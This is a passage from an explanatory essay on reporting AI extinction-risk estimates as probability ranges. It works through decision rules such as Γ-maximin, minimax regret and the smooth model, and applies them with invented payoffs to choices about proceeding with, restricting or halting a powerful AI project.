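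People can also act on AI risk without a p(doom). The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he is "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position. He still joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, partly on the grounds that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation gives the same result whether the total risk is 2 percent or 30 percent, but it requires an estimate of how much the work would reduce the risk, which may be just as hard to find. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, although he had said that nobody could give a sensible estimate of the risk.

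### How to report a range

An expert can prevent most of these problems by stating six things: the outcome, the deadline, any conditions, a best guess if there is one, the range, and what the range is. Here are three ways the imagined expert could fill them in:

| | Second-order uncertainty | Imprecise credence | Two scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | The same | The same |
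| Deadline | End of 2100 | End of 2100 | End of 2100 |
| Conditions | None; allows for the laws I expect | None; allows for the laws I expect | 10% if progress is slow, 25% if fast; fast has a 30% chance |
| Best guess | 17.5% | None | 14.5% |
| Range | 10–25% | 10–25% | 10–25% |
| What the range is | Where a month's study would probably take me | Probabilities that the evidence doesn't let me choose between | My estimates for the two scenarios |

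The range is the same in all three columns, but only the first statement would lead a government that maximises expected utility to buy the 15-unit safeguard.

An expert may answer "none" when asked for a best guess, and an interviewer shouldn't replace that answer with the midpoint of the range. An expert who gives only a lower bound should say whether they have a higher number in mind. In an interview, an expert may have time for only one sentence, such as "I'd say 17 or 18 percent by 2100 for a disaster that kills a tenth of us, and another month's work could take me to 10 or 25."

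## Choosing a policy when the probability is a range

An official who knows exactly what an expert means by "between 10 and 25 percent" still has to decide what to do about it. If the expert has a best guess, the official can use it to calculate expected utilities as usual. Otherwise, the official needs another decision rule. Decision theorists have proposed several, and a government could justify anything from building AI at full speed to not building it at all by choosing among them.

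### Three policies

So far the government has only had to accept or reject one safeguard. Now suppose companies want to build a much more powerful AI system. The government can allow the project at full speed (Proceed), allow it under costly restrictions (Safeguards) or forbid it (Halt). The system as designed is either dangerous or safe, and nobody will know which until after the decision.

| | If dangerous | If safe | Expected utility | At p = 0.10 | At p = 0.25 |
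|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −500 | 100 | 100 − 600p | 40 | −50 |
| Safeguards | −160 | 40 | 40 − 200p | 20 | −10 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here p is the probability that the system is dangerous, which the imagined expert puts between 10 and 25 percent. The payoffs are invented. In them, the restrictions prevent about two-thirds of the harm a dangerous system would do and remove 60 percent of the benefit of a safe one.

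Proceed has the highest expected utility when p is below 0.15, Safeguards when p is between 0.15 and 0.20, and Halt when p is above 0.20. A government that knew p could therefore choose easily, but the expert's range includes values in all three intervals.

Decision theorists nearly all agree on one step, discarding any dominated policy. A policy is dominated if some alternative is at least as good whatever the facts turn out to be, and better in at least one case. This step rules out none of the three policies here, because Proceed is best if the system is safe, Halt is best if it's dangerous, and Safeguards does better than Proceed if it's dangerous and better than Halt if it's safe. Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that beyond this step there are only "reasonable" ways to choose, and that under decision theory none of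 the main rules counts as more intelligent than the others.

The simplest method is to use the midpoint of the range. At p = 0.175, Proceed is worth −5, Safeguards 5 and Halt 0, so the government chooses Safeguards. The other averages calculated earlier for this range, from 15.8 to 18.2 percent, lead to the same choice. But this is just expected utility with a precise credence, and it requires weights on the values in the range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends it only to people who find some set of weights credible. The other rules are mostly for people who find no set of weights credible.

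### Maximin

*Maximin* means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst outcomes here are −500, −160 and 0, so the government halts.

The rule began in game theory, where it makes sense. If an opponent gains whatever you lose, you should expect them to do their worst. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald extended the rule to uncertainty about the world, for cases where prior probabilities don't exist or aren't known. But the world isn't an opponent, so the worst outcome may be very unlikely.

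Maximin ignores probabilities. The government would halt whether the expert said "between 10 and 25 percent" or "one in a billion". It would have no reason to ask the expert anything except whether danger is possible.

The rule also gives no guidance in the case that worries people most. Suppose every policy could end in extinction, even Halt, because another country might build the system anyway:

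| | Probability of extinction | Value if extinct | Value if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10–25% | −1,000 | 100 |
| Safeguards | 4–10% | −1,000 | 40 |
| Halt | 1–3% | −1,000 | 0 |

The worst outcome is the same under every policy, so maximin leaves a three-way tie. Such ties are hard to avoid, since an asteroid could in principle wipe us out whatever a government decides about AI. Comparing the next-worst outcomes is a bad way to break the tie, because the government would then choose Proceed, which is worth most if humanity survives but is also the policy most likely to kill everyone.

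### Γ-maximin

A cautious government can use the range by following *Γ-maximin*, which compares policies by their worst expected utility instead of their worst outcome. The government calculates each policy's expected utility for every probability function in the credal set (Γ) and chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest. Economists usually call this rule maxmin expected utility.

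In the original table, the lowest expected utilities are −50 for Proceed, −10 for Safeguards and 0 for Halt, so the government halts, as it would under maximin. Unlike under maximin, though, its choice now depends on the expert's range. If new evidence narrows the range to between 10 and 18 percent, the lowest expected utilities become −8, 4 and 0, and the government chooses Safeguards. Γ-maximin also breaks the tie in the extinction example, where the lowest expected utilities are −175, −64 and −30, which favours Halt.

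In the original table, only the top of the range affects the choice, because none of the three policies has a lower expected utility when p is lower. If the expert said "1 to 25 percent" instead of "10 to 25," the government would still halt. An expert who wanted to stop the project would only need to raise the upper figure above 20 percent. If the range ran from 0 to 100 percent, Γ-maximin would become ordinary maximin, because each policy's lowest expected utility would be the utility of its worst outcome.

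Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave Γ-maximin its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if they were using the rule with some credal set. Most of the conditions also appear in ordinary expected utility theory. For example, if you prefer one act to a second and the second to a third, you must prefer the first to the third.

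Gilboa and Schmeidler depart from ordinary theory mainly in how they treat mixtures. Ordinary theory requires that if you prefer one act to another, you still prefer it after mixing both with the same third act, say by tossing a coin to decide whether you get the third act instead. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has a guaranteed payoff, because other third acts might offset the weaknesses of one option but not the other, as a hedge does, and this could reasonably change your preference. They also add a condition they call uncertainty aversion: if you like two acts equally, you must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

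### Ellsberg's urns

Many people's bets on Ellsberg's 90-marble urn, described earlier, fit a credal set combined with a cautious rule. Another of his examples uses two urns and shows more directly what people are cautious about. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but you don't know how many of each. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of a ball drawn at random.

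*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that people typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No precise credence fits both preferences. If you'd rather bet on red in urn A than in urn B, you must think red is less than 50 percent likely in urn B, and the same reasoning applies to black. But the ball must be either red or black, so the two probabilities have to add up to 100 percent.

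Γ-maximin is consistent with preferring urn A. Suppose you think urn B could hold anything from 40 to 60 red balls. The expected value of a bet on either colour in urn B could then be as low as $40, while a bet on urn A has an expected value of $50. The example also shows why someone might accept the condition about mixtures. If you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B, your chance of winning is exactly 50 percent, however many red balls there are.

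Economists call uncertainty *ambiguity* when the probabilities themselves are unknown, as they are here. A preference for known probabilities is *ambiguity aversion*. Ambiguity is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, although Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Knight thought people still form a probability in such cases and act on it.

People also show ambiguity aversion outside urn experiments. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) cites an experiment in which researchers asked 90 pedestrians in Berkeley, California, what they would pay for bets on the temperature in San Francisco and in Istanbul. The bets for each city came in complementary pairs, so one bet in each pair had to win. The average price was about $41 for San Francisco and about $25 for Istanbul. Thinking Istanbul was warmer or colder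 could explain a low price for one of the Istanbul bets, but not for both bets in a pair. Other experiments, though, have found people who prefer the ambiguous bet.

The main objection to such choices is that they break a principle central to Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Roughly, if two acts have the same payoff in some case, that payoff shouldn't affect which act you prefer. In the 90-marble urn, the bets on "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow" add the same prize for yellow to the bets on red and on blue. By Savage's principle, someone who prefers the bet on red to the bet on blue should also prefer "red or yellow" to "blue or yellow", but many people switch to "blue or yellow".

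A defender can reply that the extra prize affects the two bets differently. "Blue or yellow" covers exactly 60 of the 90 marbles, so the prize removes the ambiguity from the bet on blue. It makes the bet on red ambiguous, where before the chance of winning was known. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, accept that it's debatable whether this justifies breaking the principle, but they have no doubt that many people would still feel justified after thinking it over.

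Savage defended his principles as ones a person would want to follow on reflection. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform" to them. By Savage's own test, the principles aren't binding on everyone. This shows that a person can remain averse to ambiguity after reflection, not that they are required to be.

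Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, is the suspicion of a trick mentioned earlier. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers you a bet may be able to influence the result, so avoiding urn B could be a sensible habit even for a person with precise credences. The same explanation could apply to AI if the range comes from a company that wants permission to build. But an official who suspects the company of understating the danger should correct the range before choosing a decision rule.

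### α-maxmin

Γ-maximin takes no account of the possibility that p is only 10 percent. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that decision-makers weigh the worst case against the best. *α-maxmin* applies this idea to a credal set:

score = α × lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × highest expected utility

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and measures caution. At α = 1, the rule is Γ-maximin. At α = 0, the government looks only at the most favourable probability. (Some writers put α on the highest figure instead, so a reader should check which way round it goes.)

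In the original table, Proceed scores 40 − 90α, Safeguards 20 − 30α and Halt 0. The government therefore proceeds if α is below 1/3, chooses Safeguards if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and halts if α is above 2/3.

α-maxmin usefully separates what people believe from how they react to not knowing. Klibanoff and colleagues criticize Γ-maximin for combining the two. Suppose one government halts, as if its range were 10 to 25 percent, and another chooses Safeguards, as if its range were 10 to 18 percent. The second government may have better information, or it may have the same information and be less cautious. α-maxmin can represent the latter case by giving both governments the same range and the second a lower α. Ghirardato and colleagues set out conditions under which an observer could infer both the set of probabilities and α from a person's choices. On their account, Γ-maximin is the most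 ambiguity-averse way of responding to a given set.

With this particular table, however, nobody could tell an α-maxmin government from one with a precise credence. Proceed and Safeguards both do worse as p rises, and Halt stays the same. Every policy's lowest expected utility is therefore its value at p = 0.25, and its highest is its value at p = 0.10. Expected utility is a straight-line function of p, so a weighted average of a policy's values at two probabilities equals its value at the weighted average of those probabilities:

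α × EU(0.25) + (1 − α) × EU(0.10) = EU(0.10 + 0.15α)

A government with α = 1/3 acts as if p were exactly 15 percent, and one with α = 2/3 acts as if it were 20 percent. The best policy changes at these two values of p. A government with α = 1/2 makes the same choice as one that uses the midpoint, 17.5 percent. So an official who says "we're being moderately cautious about an unknown probability" may favor the same policy as one who says "we think it's 17.5 percent."

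### When halting has a cost

This shortcut works only if no policy does better as p rises. Halting a safe project might do harm, for instance by depriving patients of treatments the system would have discovered. Suppose Halt is worth −30 if the system is safe and still 0 if it is dangerous. Its expected utility is then −30(1 − p), which rises from −27 at p = 0.10 to −22.5 at p = 0.25, so Halt does worst when danger is least likely.

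| | Worst outcome | Lowest expected utility | Where the lowest figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −500 | −50 | p = 0.25 |
| Safeguards | −160 | −10 | p = 0.25 |
| Halt | −30 | −27 | p = 0.10 |

A government that uses maximin still halts, because −30 is the best of the worst outcomes. One that uses Γ-maximin switches to Safeguards.

The scores in the last column are odd because, under Γ-maximin, the government judges Proceed and Safeguards as if the system were quite likely to be dangerous, but judges Halt as if it probably weren't. No single probability in the credal set produces all three scores. This inconsistency would change the decision if the loss from halting a safe project were 12 units instead of 30. At p = 0.25, Halt would be worth −9 and Safeguards −10, so a government certain of 25 percent would halt. Under Γ-maximin, Halt would score −10.8, its value at p = 0.10,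 and the government would choose Safeguards.

A critic can call this inconsistent, since the probability of danger is the same whichever policy the government chooses. A defender would reply that each score is the expected utility a policy guarantees no matter which member of the set is right, not a prediction, and that different policies are vulnerable to different mistakes.

α-maxmin has a related peculiarity, because it depends only on a policy's lowest and highest expected utilities. Imagine a programme of emergency shelters worth −10 at p = 0.10 and 20 at p = 0.25. It would get exactly the same score as Safeguards for every α, although shelters are useful when danger is likely and Safeguards does best when it isn't.

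### Minimax regret

Dominitz and Manski recount that Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, criticised maximin for its pessimism and suggested *minimax regret* instead, which means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A policy's *regret* is how much worse it does than the best policy available in the same circumstances. A bad outcome therefore doesn't count against a policy if every alternative would have been as bad.

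With the original payoffs, a government can measure regret in expected utilities, by comparing policies at each possible p, or in outcomes, by comparing them if the system is dangerous and if it is safe:

| | Regret at p = 0.10 | Regret at p = 0.25 | Larger of the two | Regret if dangerous | Regret if safe | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
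| Safeguards | 20 | 10 | **20** | 160 | 60 | 160 |
| Halt | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100 | **100** |

(Regret at values of p between 0.10 and 0.25 never exceeds the larger of the figures at the two ends.)

Minimax regret favours Safeguards when regret is measured in expected utilities, but Halt when it is measured in outcomes. The outcome version, like maximin, makes no use of the expert's range. Which version applies depends on what the government treats as unknown. It compares outcomes if the unknown is whether the system is dangerous, and expected utilities if the unknown is the correct probability. According to Dominitz and Manski, econometricians usually compare expected utilities, treating each possible probability distribution as a separate state of the world. An official who has obtained a range from an expert should do the same.

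Manski adds that minimax regret favours diversification when a planner can give different people different treatments. If doctors don't know which of two drugs is better, giving one to some patients and the other to the rest limits the largest possible mistake. Under Manski's formula, a planner choosing between Proceed and Halt would allow 4/9 of AI projects and forbid the rest, and the largest regret would be about 22. But this assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of projects. If a single dangerous system could cause the whole loss, allowing fewer than half of the projects might not reduce the danger much.

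Regret also depends on which policies are on the list, including ones the government would never adopt. Suppose somebody suggests Race, a crash programme that doubles both the gains and the losses of Proceed. At p = 0.10, Race is worth 80, so the regret of every other policy there is now measured against 80. The largest regrets become 100 for Race, 50 for Proceed, 60 for Safeguards and 80 for Halt. Proceed now has the smallest, so the government would switch to it from Safeguards. A lobbyist who understood the rule could exploit this by suggesting a policy that the government will reject, just to change which of the others it chooses.

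### E-admissibility and maximality

Except when there are ties, each of these rules picks out a single best policy. Isaac Levi thought that sometimes there isn't one. Under his rule, *E-admissibility*, a policy is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability function in the credal set. All three policies are permissible here, because Proceed is best at 10 percent, Safeguards at 17 percent, and Halt at 25 percent.

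Walley's rule, *maximality*, is more lenient. It permits a policy unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every function in the set. It again permits all three policies.

These tests do exclude policies when the range is narrower. If the expert says "10 to 18 percent", Halt fails both tests, because Safeguards is better at every probability in that range. If the expert says "16 to 19 percent", only Safeguards remains.

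The two rules give different results for compromises that are never the best choice. Suppose Safeguards yields 10 fewer units of utility whether or not the system is dangerous, so that its expected utility is 30 − 200p. At every p, either Proceed or Halt is now better than Safeguards, so Safeguards is not E-admissible. But Proceed is better only when p is below 17.5 percent, and Halt only when p is above 15 percent. Neither is better across the whole range, so Safeguards is still maximal.

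One argument for Levi's stricter test is that the government could do better than the costlier Safeguards by choosing at random between proceeding and halting. If it proceeded with a probability of 30 percent and otherwise halted, its expected utility would be 30 − 180p, which is higher than that of Safeguards at every p in the range. Most governments would refuse to decide this way. If they refuse, maximality seems the fairer test, since no policy they would consider is clearly better than Safeguards.

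Jon Williamson objects that credal sets lead to paralysis, because a person who finds the options incomparable has no way to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that allowing for incomparable options was one of the reasons to use credal sets. This is a good defence of credal sets as a description of belief, but it doesn't tell the government which policy to choose. Levi allowed a second test among the policies that pass the first, such as comparing their worst cases, which here would select Halt. The government could also decide on other grounds, such as which policy is easiest to reverse, although this freedom can cause problems over a series of decisions.

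### The smooth model

Γ-maximin gives full weight to the least favourable probability in the set, however far-fetched it is. A government that can put weights on the possible values of p doesn't have to go that far to be cautious. The *smooth model* of Klibanoff and colleagues works in three steps. The government calculates a policy's expected utility at each possible p. It then applies a function, φ, which rises more and more slowly, so that a fall in expected utility counts for more than an equal rise. Finally, it averages the results using the weights:

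score = w₁φ(EU at p₁) + w₂φ(EU at p₂) + …

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility, and only the mean of p matters. If φ curves, the spread of p matters too. Economists use a curved function to represent a dislike of risky outcomes. Klibanoff and colleagues add φ as a second function for uncertainty about the probability, and treat its shape as a matter of taste.

One convenient choice is φ(u) = −exp(−λu), where a higher λ means more aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the government puts a weight of 1/2 on 10 percent and 1/2 on 25 percent. With λ = 0.01, Safeguards scores:

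½ × −exp(−0.01 × 20) + ½ × −exp(−0.01 × −10) = −0.962

Halt scores −1 and Proceed −1.160, so the government chooses Safeguards. With λ = 0.1, Safeguards scores −1.427, Halt −1 and Proceed −74.2, so the government chooses Halt.

The scores are easier to understand if we convert each one into the guaranteed expected utility that would be equally good:

| λ | Proceed | Safeguards | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
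| Close to 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | Safeguards |
| 0.01 | −14.8 | 3.9 | 0 | Safeguards |
| 0.1 | −43.1 | −3.6 | 0 | Halt |
| Extremely large | −50 | −10 | 0 | Halt |

The top row matches the midpoint calculation, and the bottom row matches Γ-maximin. The choice switches from Safeguards to Halt at a λ of about 0.048.

The meaning of a λ of 0.01 depends on the units of utility. If we multiplied every payoff by ten, we would have to divide λ by ten to get the same choices. To find their own λ, officials could ask themselves what guaranteed utility they would accept in place of a policy whose expected utility is equally likely to be 20 or −10. An answer of 5 means they are not averse to ambiguity, and an answer of 3.9 means their λ is 0.01.

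Klibanoff and colleagues use an example to show why someone might treat the weights differently from other probabilities. A manager's experts report different chances of success for a venture. The manager might think there is a 20 percent chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but regard that figure as much shakier than a 20 percent chance in a lottery, and so want to be more careful. A supporter of expected utility would answer that if 20 percent is the manager's credence, its shakiness is a reason to look for more evidence but not to choose differently today. This is the same disagreement as the one about Savage's principle, and the smooth model doesn't settle it.

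### Matching the rule to the meaning

Whether some of these methods are justified depends on what the expert means by the range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Katie Steele observed that a credal set can justify Ellsberg's choices only if the person's belief really is imprecise. Someone who has an exact credence but can't identify it should want to maximise expected utility at that credence, and no exact credence fits those choices. So if "between 10 and 25 percent" is only a noisy report of 14 percent, a government that halts the project by applying Γ-maximin to the range is doing so because of how the expert rounds numbers.

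The smooth model, by contrast, needs weights, so it suits second-order uncertainty or a panel of experts whose reliability the government can judge, but not an expert who declines to give weights.

Choosing a policy is most awkward when the range comes from an evidence gap. The imagined expert's figures were 10 percent for, 75 percent against and 15 percent ignorance. The three methods described earlier converted them into probabilities of 11.8, 17.5 and 21.7 percent. With this payoff table, the first probability leads to Proceed, the second to Safeguards and the third to Halt.

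Maximin over outcomes doesn't suit any of these meanings, because each of them tells the government something about how likely the danger is.

| What the range means | Rules that make sense | Choice in the original table |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across people | Expected utility after pooling; the rules for an imprecise credence if nobody can defend the weights | Safeguards if two experts count equally (17.5%); Proceed if nine say 10% and one says 25% (11.5%) |
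| Spread across scenarios | Expected utility after weighting the scenarios | Proceed if fast progress has a 30% chance (14.5%) |
| Noise | Expected utility at the underlying credence, after asking again | Proceed if the credence is 14% |
| Second-order uncertainty | Expected utility at the mean; the smooth model for a government averse to ambiguity | Safeguards at a mean of 17.5%; Halt if λ is above about 0.048, with half the weight on each end |
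| Imprecise credence | E-admissibility or maximality to exclude policies, then Γ-maximin, α-maxmin or minimax regret over expected utilities | Nothing excluded; then Halt under Γ-maximin, Safeguards under minimax regret, and any of the three under α-maxmin |
| Evidence gap | Expected utility after a conversion whose assumptions the government accepts; Γ-maximin if Belief and Plausibility are true bounds on the probability | Proceed, Safeguards or Halt, depending on the conversion; Halt under Γ-maximin |

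## Learning and acting in stages when the probability is a range

So far we have assumed that the government chooses its policy once, using the evidence it already has. It could instead commission a study or test the AI system, then choose once it has the results. If its credence is precise, free evidence can't lower its expected utility, but if its credence is imprecise, some decision rules would have it give up something of value to avoid the evidence.

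### What a study is worth

In the previous section's payoff table, where p is the probability of danger, Proceed is worth 100 − 600p, Safeguards 40 − 200p and Halt 0. Suppose the expert thinks p is equally likely to be 10 or 25 percent. Without more evidence, the government chooses Safeguards, which is worth 5 at the mean of 17.5 percent.

Suppose a study would reveal which figure is right. The government would proceed if the answer were 10 percent, for an expected payoff of 40 units, and halt if it were 25 percent, for an expected payoff of 0. Before seeing the result, it expects 20 units on average. That is 15 more than it expects without the study, so it should commission the study if the fee and the losses from delay total less than 15 units.

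A less reliable study is worth less, and may be worth nothing:

| How often the study points to the right figure | If it points to 10% | If it points to 25% | Expected utility with the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Proceed (p = 10%) | Halt (p = 25%) | 20 | 15 |
| 80% of the time | Proceed (p = 13%) | Halt (p = 22%) | 11 | 6 |
| 60% of the time | Safeguards (p = 16%) | Safeguards (p = 19%) | 5 | 0 |

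The study in the last row does move the government's credence, but never far enough to change its choice.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never has a negative value for someone who maximises expected utility. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain why. Without the evidence, you have to pick one act and accept its average across all the possible findings. With it, you can pick the best act for each finding, and the average of the best can't be lower than the best average:

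Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here f(j, k) is the probability of finding k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that finding.

Evidence is free in this sense only if getting it doesn't change the payoffs. If somebody tells you who the murderer is in *Murder on the Orient Express* while you are deciding whether to read it, the book becomes less fun. A safety test wouldn't be free either if criminals learned from the published results how to misuse the system.

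### A test that widens the range

Good's proof assumes precise credences. To see what can go wrong without them, suppose the government is sure that the probability of danger is exactly 10 percent, but knows very little about a safety test it could run. The test's hit rate, *h*, is the share of dangerous systems it flags. Its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of safe systems it flags. Each could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. If the test flags the system, the probability of danger becomes:

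0.1*h* / (0.1*h* + 0.9*f*)

This is lowest, at about 2 percent, when *h* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.9, and highest, at 33 percent, when *h* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.2. The same calculation for a system that passes gives about 1 to 47 percent. So the probability starts out exact and becomes a wide range whatever the test finds, which is called *dilation*.

| | Probability of danger | Lowest expected utility: Proceed | Safeguards | Halt | Choice under Γ-maximin |
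|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 40 | 20 | 0 | Proceed |
| After a flag | 2–33% | −100 | −27 | 0 | Halt |
| After a pass | 1–47% | −182 | −54 | 0 | Halt |

A government that follows Γ-maximin would proceed if it skipped the test but halt if it ran the test, whatever the result. If it can foresee this, it values testing at 0 and not testing at 40, so it would give up as much as 40 units to avoid a free test.

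The range widens in both cases because the government hasn't ruled out that the test works in reverse. If *h* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.9, the test flags safe systems more often than dangerous ones, so a pass is evidence of danger. No single probability function in the credal set makes both results evidence of danger, but Γ-maximin judges Proceed by one function after a flag and a different one after a pass.

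Suppose the government learns that the test is no worse than chance, so *h* is at least as high as *f*. A flag can now only raise the probability of danger, to between 10 and 33 percent, and a pass can only lower it, to between 1 and 10 percent. Neither range extends to both sides of 10 percent, so this is no longer dilation in the strict sense. The government would halt after a flag and proceed after a pass, which sounds sensible.

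But the government would still rather not run the test, because the test might flag 90 percent of all systems, safe or dangerous, and the government would then usually halt for no reason. In that case, testing is worth only 4 units, compared with 40 for proceeding untested. Ruling out dilation therefore isn't enough to make a Γ-maximin government want evidence.

### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue that imprecise credences are irrational. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his puzzle, White knows whether some claim is true and you have no idea, so your credence in it runs from 0 to 100 percent. He takes a fair coin and writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses the coin. It lands with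 the claim facing up.

Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50 percent. Now you know the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads should equal your credence in the claim, which ranges from 0 to 100 percent. If the denial had landed face up, your credence in heads would have had the same range. White thinks this is absurd, because you seem to have learned nothing about how the coin landed. And if you knew before the toss that your credence would end up at 0 to 100 percent either way, it should have had that range already.

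James Joyce replies that what you saw is relevant to whether the coin landed heads. Someone sure the claim was true would take the result as proof of heads, and someone sure it was false would take it as proof of tails. The result is irrelevant only to someone whose credence in the claim is exactly 50 percent. If we imagine the credal set as a committee, every member updates correctly, and each member's later credence in heads still averages 50 percent across the possible results.

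Your final belief also depends on whether you see the claim or the denial, even though the range is the same either way. A committee member who moves to 90 percent after seeing the claim would have moved to 10 percent after seeing the denial.

In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that this reply fails because Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the Reflection Principle, the rule that ties today's credence to the ones you expect to have later. Defenders of the account must therefore either give a good reason to reject the principle or accept a precise credence in White's case.

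Joyce's reply explains why nobody on the committee has made a mistake. It helps less if someone has to bet on heads under Γ-maximin, because the bet's lowest expected utility is the same after either result.

### Belief inertia

Evidence can also leave a credal set unchanged. Suppose somebody who knows nothing about AI starts with a credence in danger of 0 to 100 percent, then sees ten independent warning signs, each twice as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. The signs multiply the odds of danger by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A starting probability of 10 percent rises above 99 percent, but one in a million rises only to 0.1 percent. Every final probability can be reached from some starting probability in the range, so the range is still 0 to 100 percent, and would be even after a million warnings.

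Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. It didn't trouble Peter Walley, because complete ignorance is a strange state that we shouldn't expect to be useful, and evidence can still shift a range that starts almost as wide. If the range starts at 1 to 99 percent, for example, the same ten warnings move it to between 91 and nearly 100 percent. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that nobody is ever legitimately in a state of complete ignorance.

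This works, but the result now depends on where the starting range ends. If the range starts at 0.01 to 99.99 percent, the ten warnings raise the lower end only to 9 percent. Someone who knows almost nothing has little reason to choose one starting range over the other.

Only the upper end of the range matters for these three policies under Γ-maximin, so inertia can keep a cautious government from ever allowing the project. If the upper end starts at 25 percent, one reassuring test that safe systems pass twice as often as dangerous ones lowers it to 14 percent, and the government proceeds. If it starts at 99 percent, the system must pass nine such tests before the government will allow the project even with safeguards. If it starts at 100 percent, the government will halt the project forever, however many tests the system passes.

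### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga's argument for precise credences needs no new evidence at all, only two choices in a row. In a version for the imagined expert, whose credence in catastrophe is 10 to 25 percent, a bookmaker offers two tickets:

- For £18, a ticket that pays £100 if there is a catastrophe.
- For £80, a ticket that pays £100 if there isn't.

The expected gain is between −£8 and £7 for the catastrophe ticket and between −£5 and £10 for the no-catastrophe ticket. Applied to each ticket separately, Γ-maximin rejects both. Yet the two tickets together cost £98 and are certain to pay £100.

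Nobody with a precise credence would refuse both. The catastrophe ticket is a good buy above 18 percent, and the no-catastrophe ticket is a good buy below 20 percent, so at least one is always worth having. (Buying both isn't compulsory. Someone at 50 percent would do better to buy only the catastrophe ticket.) Elga's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose you know in advance that you'll be offered both tickets, you care only about money, and your opinion about catastrophe won't change in between. Then refusing both is irrational, because buying both is better whatever happens.
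2. If imprecise credences can be rational, some acceptable rule must connect them to choices.
3. Every such rule either allows you to refuse both tickets, or dictates exact betting prices, or makes your choice about the later ticket depend on something that shouldn't matter.
4. So perfectly rational people have precise credences.

The midpoint rule sets an exact price for each ticket. An expert who used 17.5 percent would avoid the trap by refusing the catastrophe ticket and buying the other. But if the evidence can justify paying exactly £17.50 for a ticket, Elga sees no reason why it can't justify a credence of exactly 17.5 percent.

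Another proposal is that acting narrows the expert's credences. When the expert turns down the catastrophe ticket, the range shrinks to 10 to 18 percent, and the other ticket becomes a good buy. Elga objects that the expert's opinion would then change without any evidence. By the same reasoning, a person unsure about the weather would have to become confident of rain just by putting on a poncho.

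Defenders have also suggested that when you refuse one ticket, you should plan to buy the other and keep to that plan. Another suggestion is to judge whole sequences of choices, so that each refusal is fine by itself but refusing both is irrational. Elga gives the same answer to both. Suppose Sally cares only about money. Buying the ticket in front of her has the same consequences whether or not she turned one down a minute ago, so what counts as rational for her should also be the same. If breaking a plan loses her no money, it's hard to see why she should keep it.

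Supporters of "resolute choice" disagree, because people who keep their plans can end up better off by their own standards. The case for resolute choice is stronger when the chooser is a government. A government that has written a plan into law or a contract usually faces consequences for breaking it, so its earlier choice does affect what it now stands to lose.

Isaac Levi denied that refusing both tickets is irrational. On his view, you may use one permissible probability for one choice and a different one for the next. Elga admits he has no further argument against this and can only ask readers to imagine someone turning down a guaranteed £2. The example is powerful, but it assumes that an undecided person isn't entitled to stay undecided, which is the point in dispute. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also reply to Elga that people with imprecise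 credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

For Γ-maximin itself, the argument turned out to contain a mistake. It assumed that a person who follows the rule judges each ticket in isolation, even though they know both are coming. Suppose the expert thinks ahead:

- If they buy the catastrophe ticket, they will then compare holding it alone, with a lowest expected gain of −£8, with holding both tickets, for a certain £2. They will buy the other one.
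- If they don't buy it, they will compare −£5 with nothing, and refuse the other one too.

So the choice at the start is between £2 and nothing, and the expert buys both tickets. Unlike a plan, a ticket the expert already holds changes how much money the next choice will bring. Elga (2012) accepted this correction in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Teddy Seidenfeld had argued for it in correspondence, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had made it independently.

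The expert has to know that the other ticket is coming. If two government departments each applied Γ-maximin to their own budgets, they could turn down a pair of measures that together were certain to pay off. A government that uses the rule should therefore judge its AI measures together.

### Why Γ-maximin can reverse its own plans

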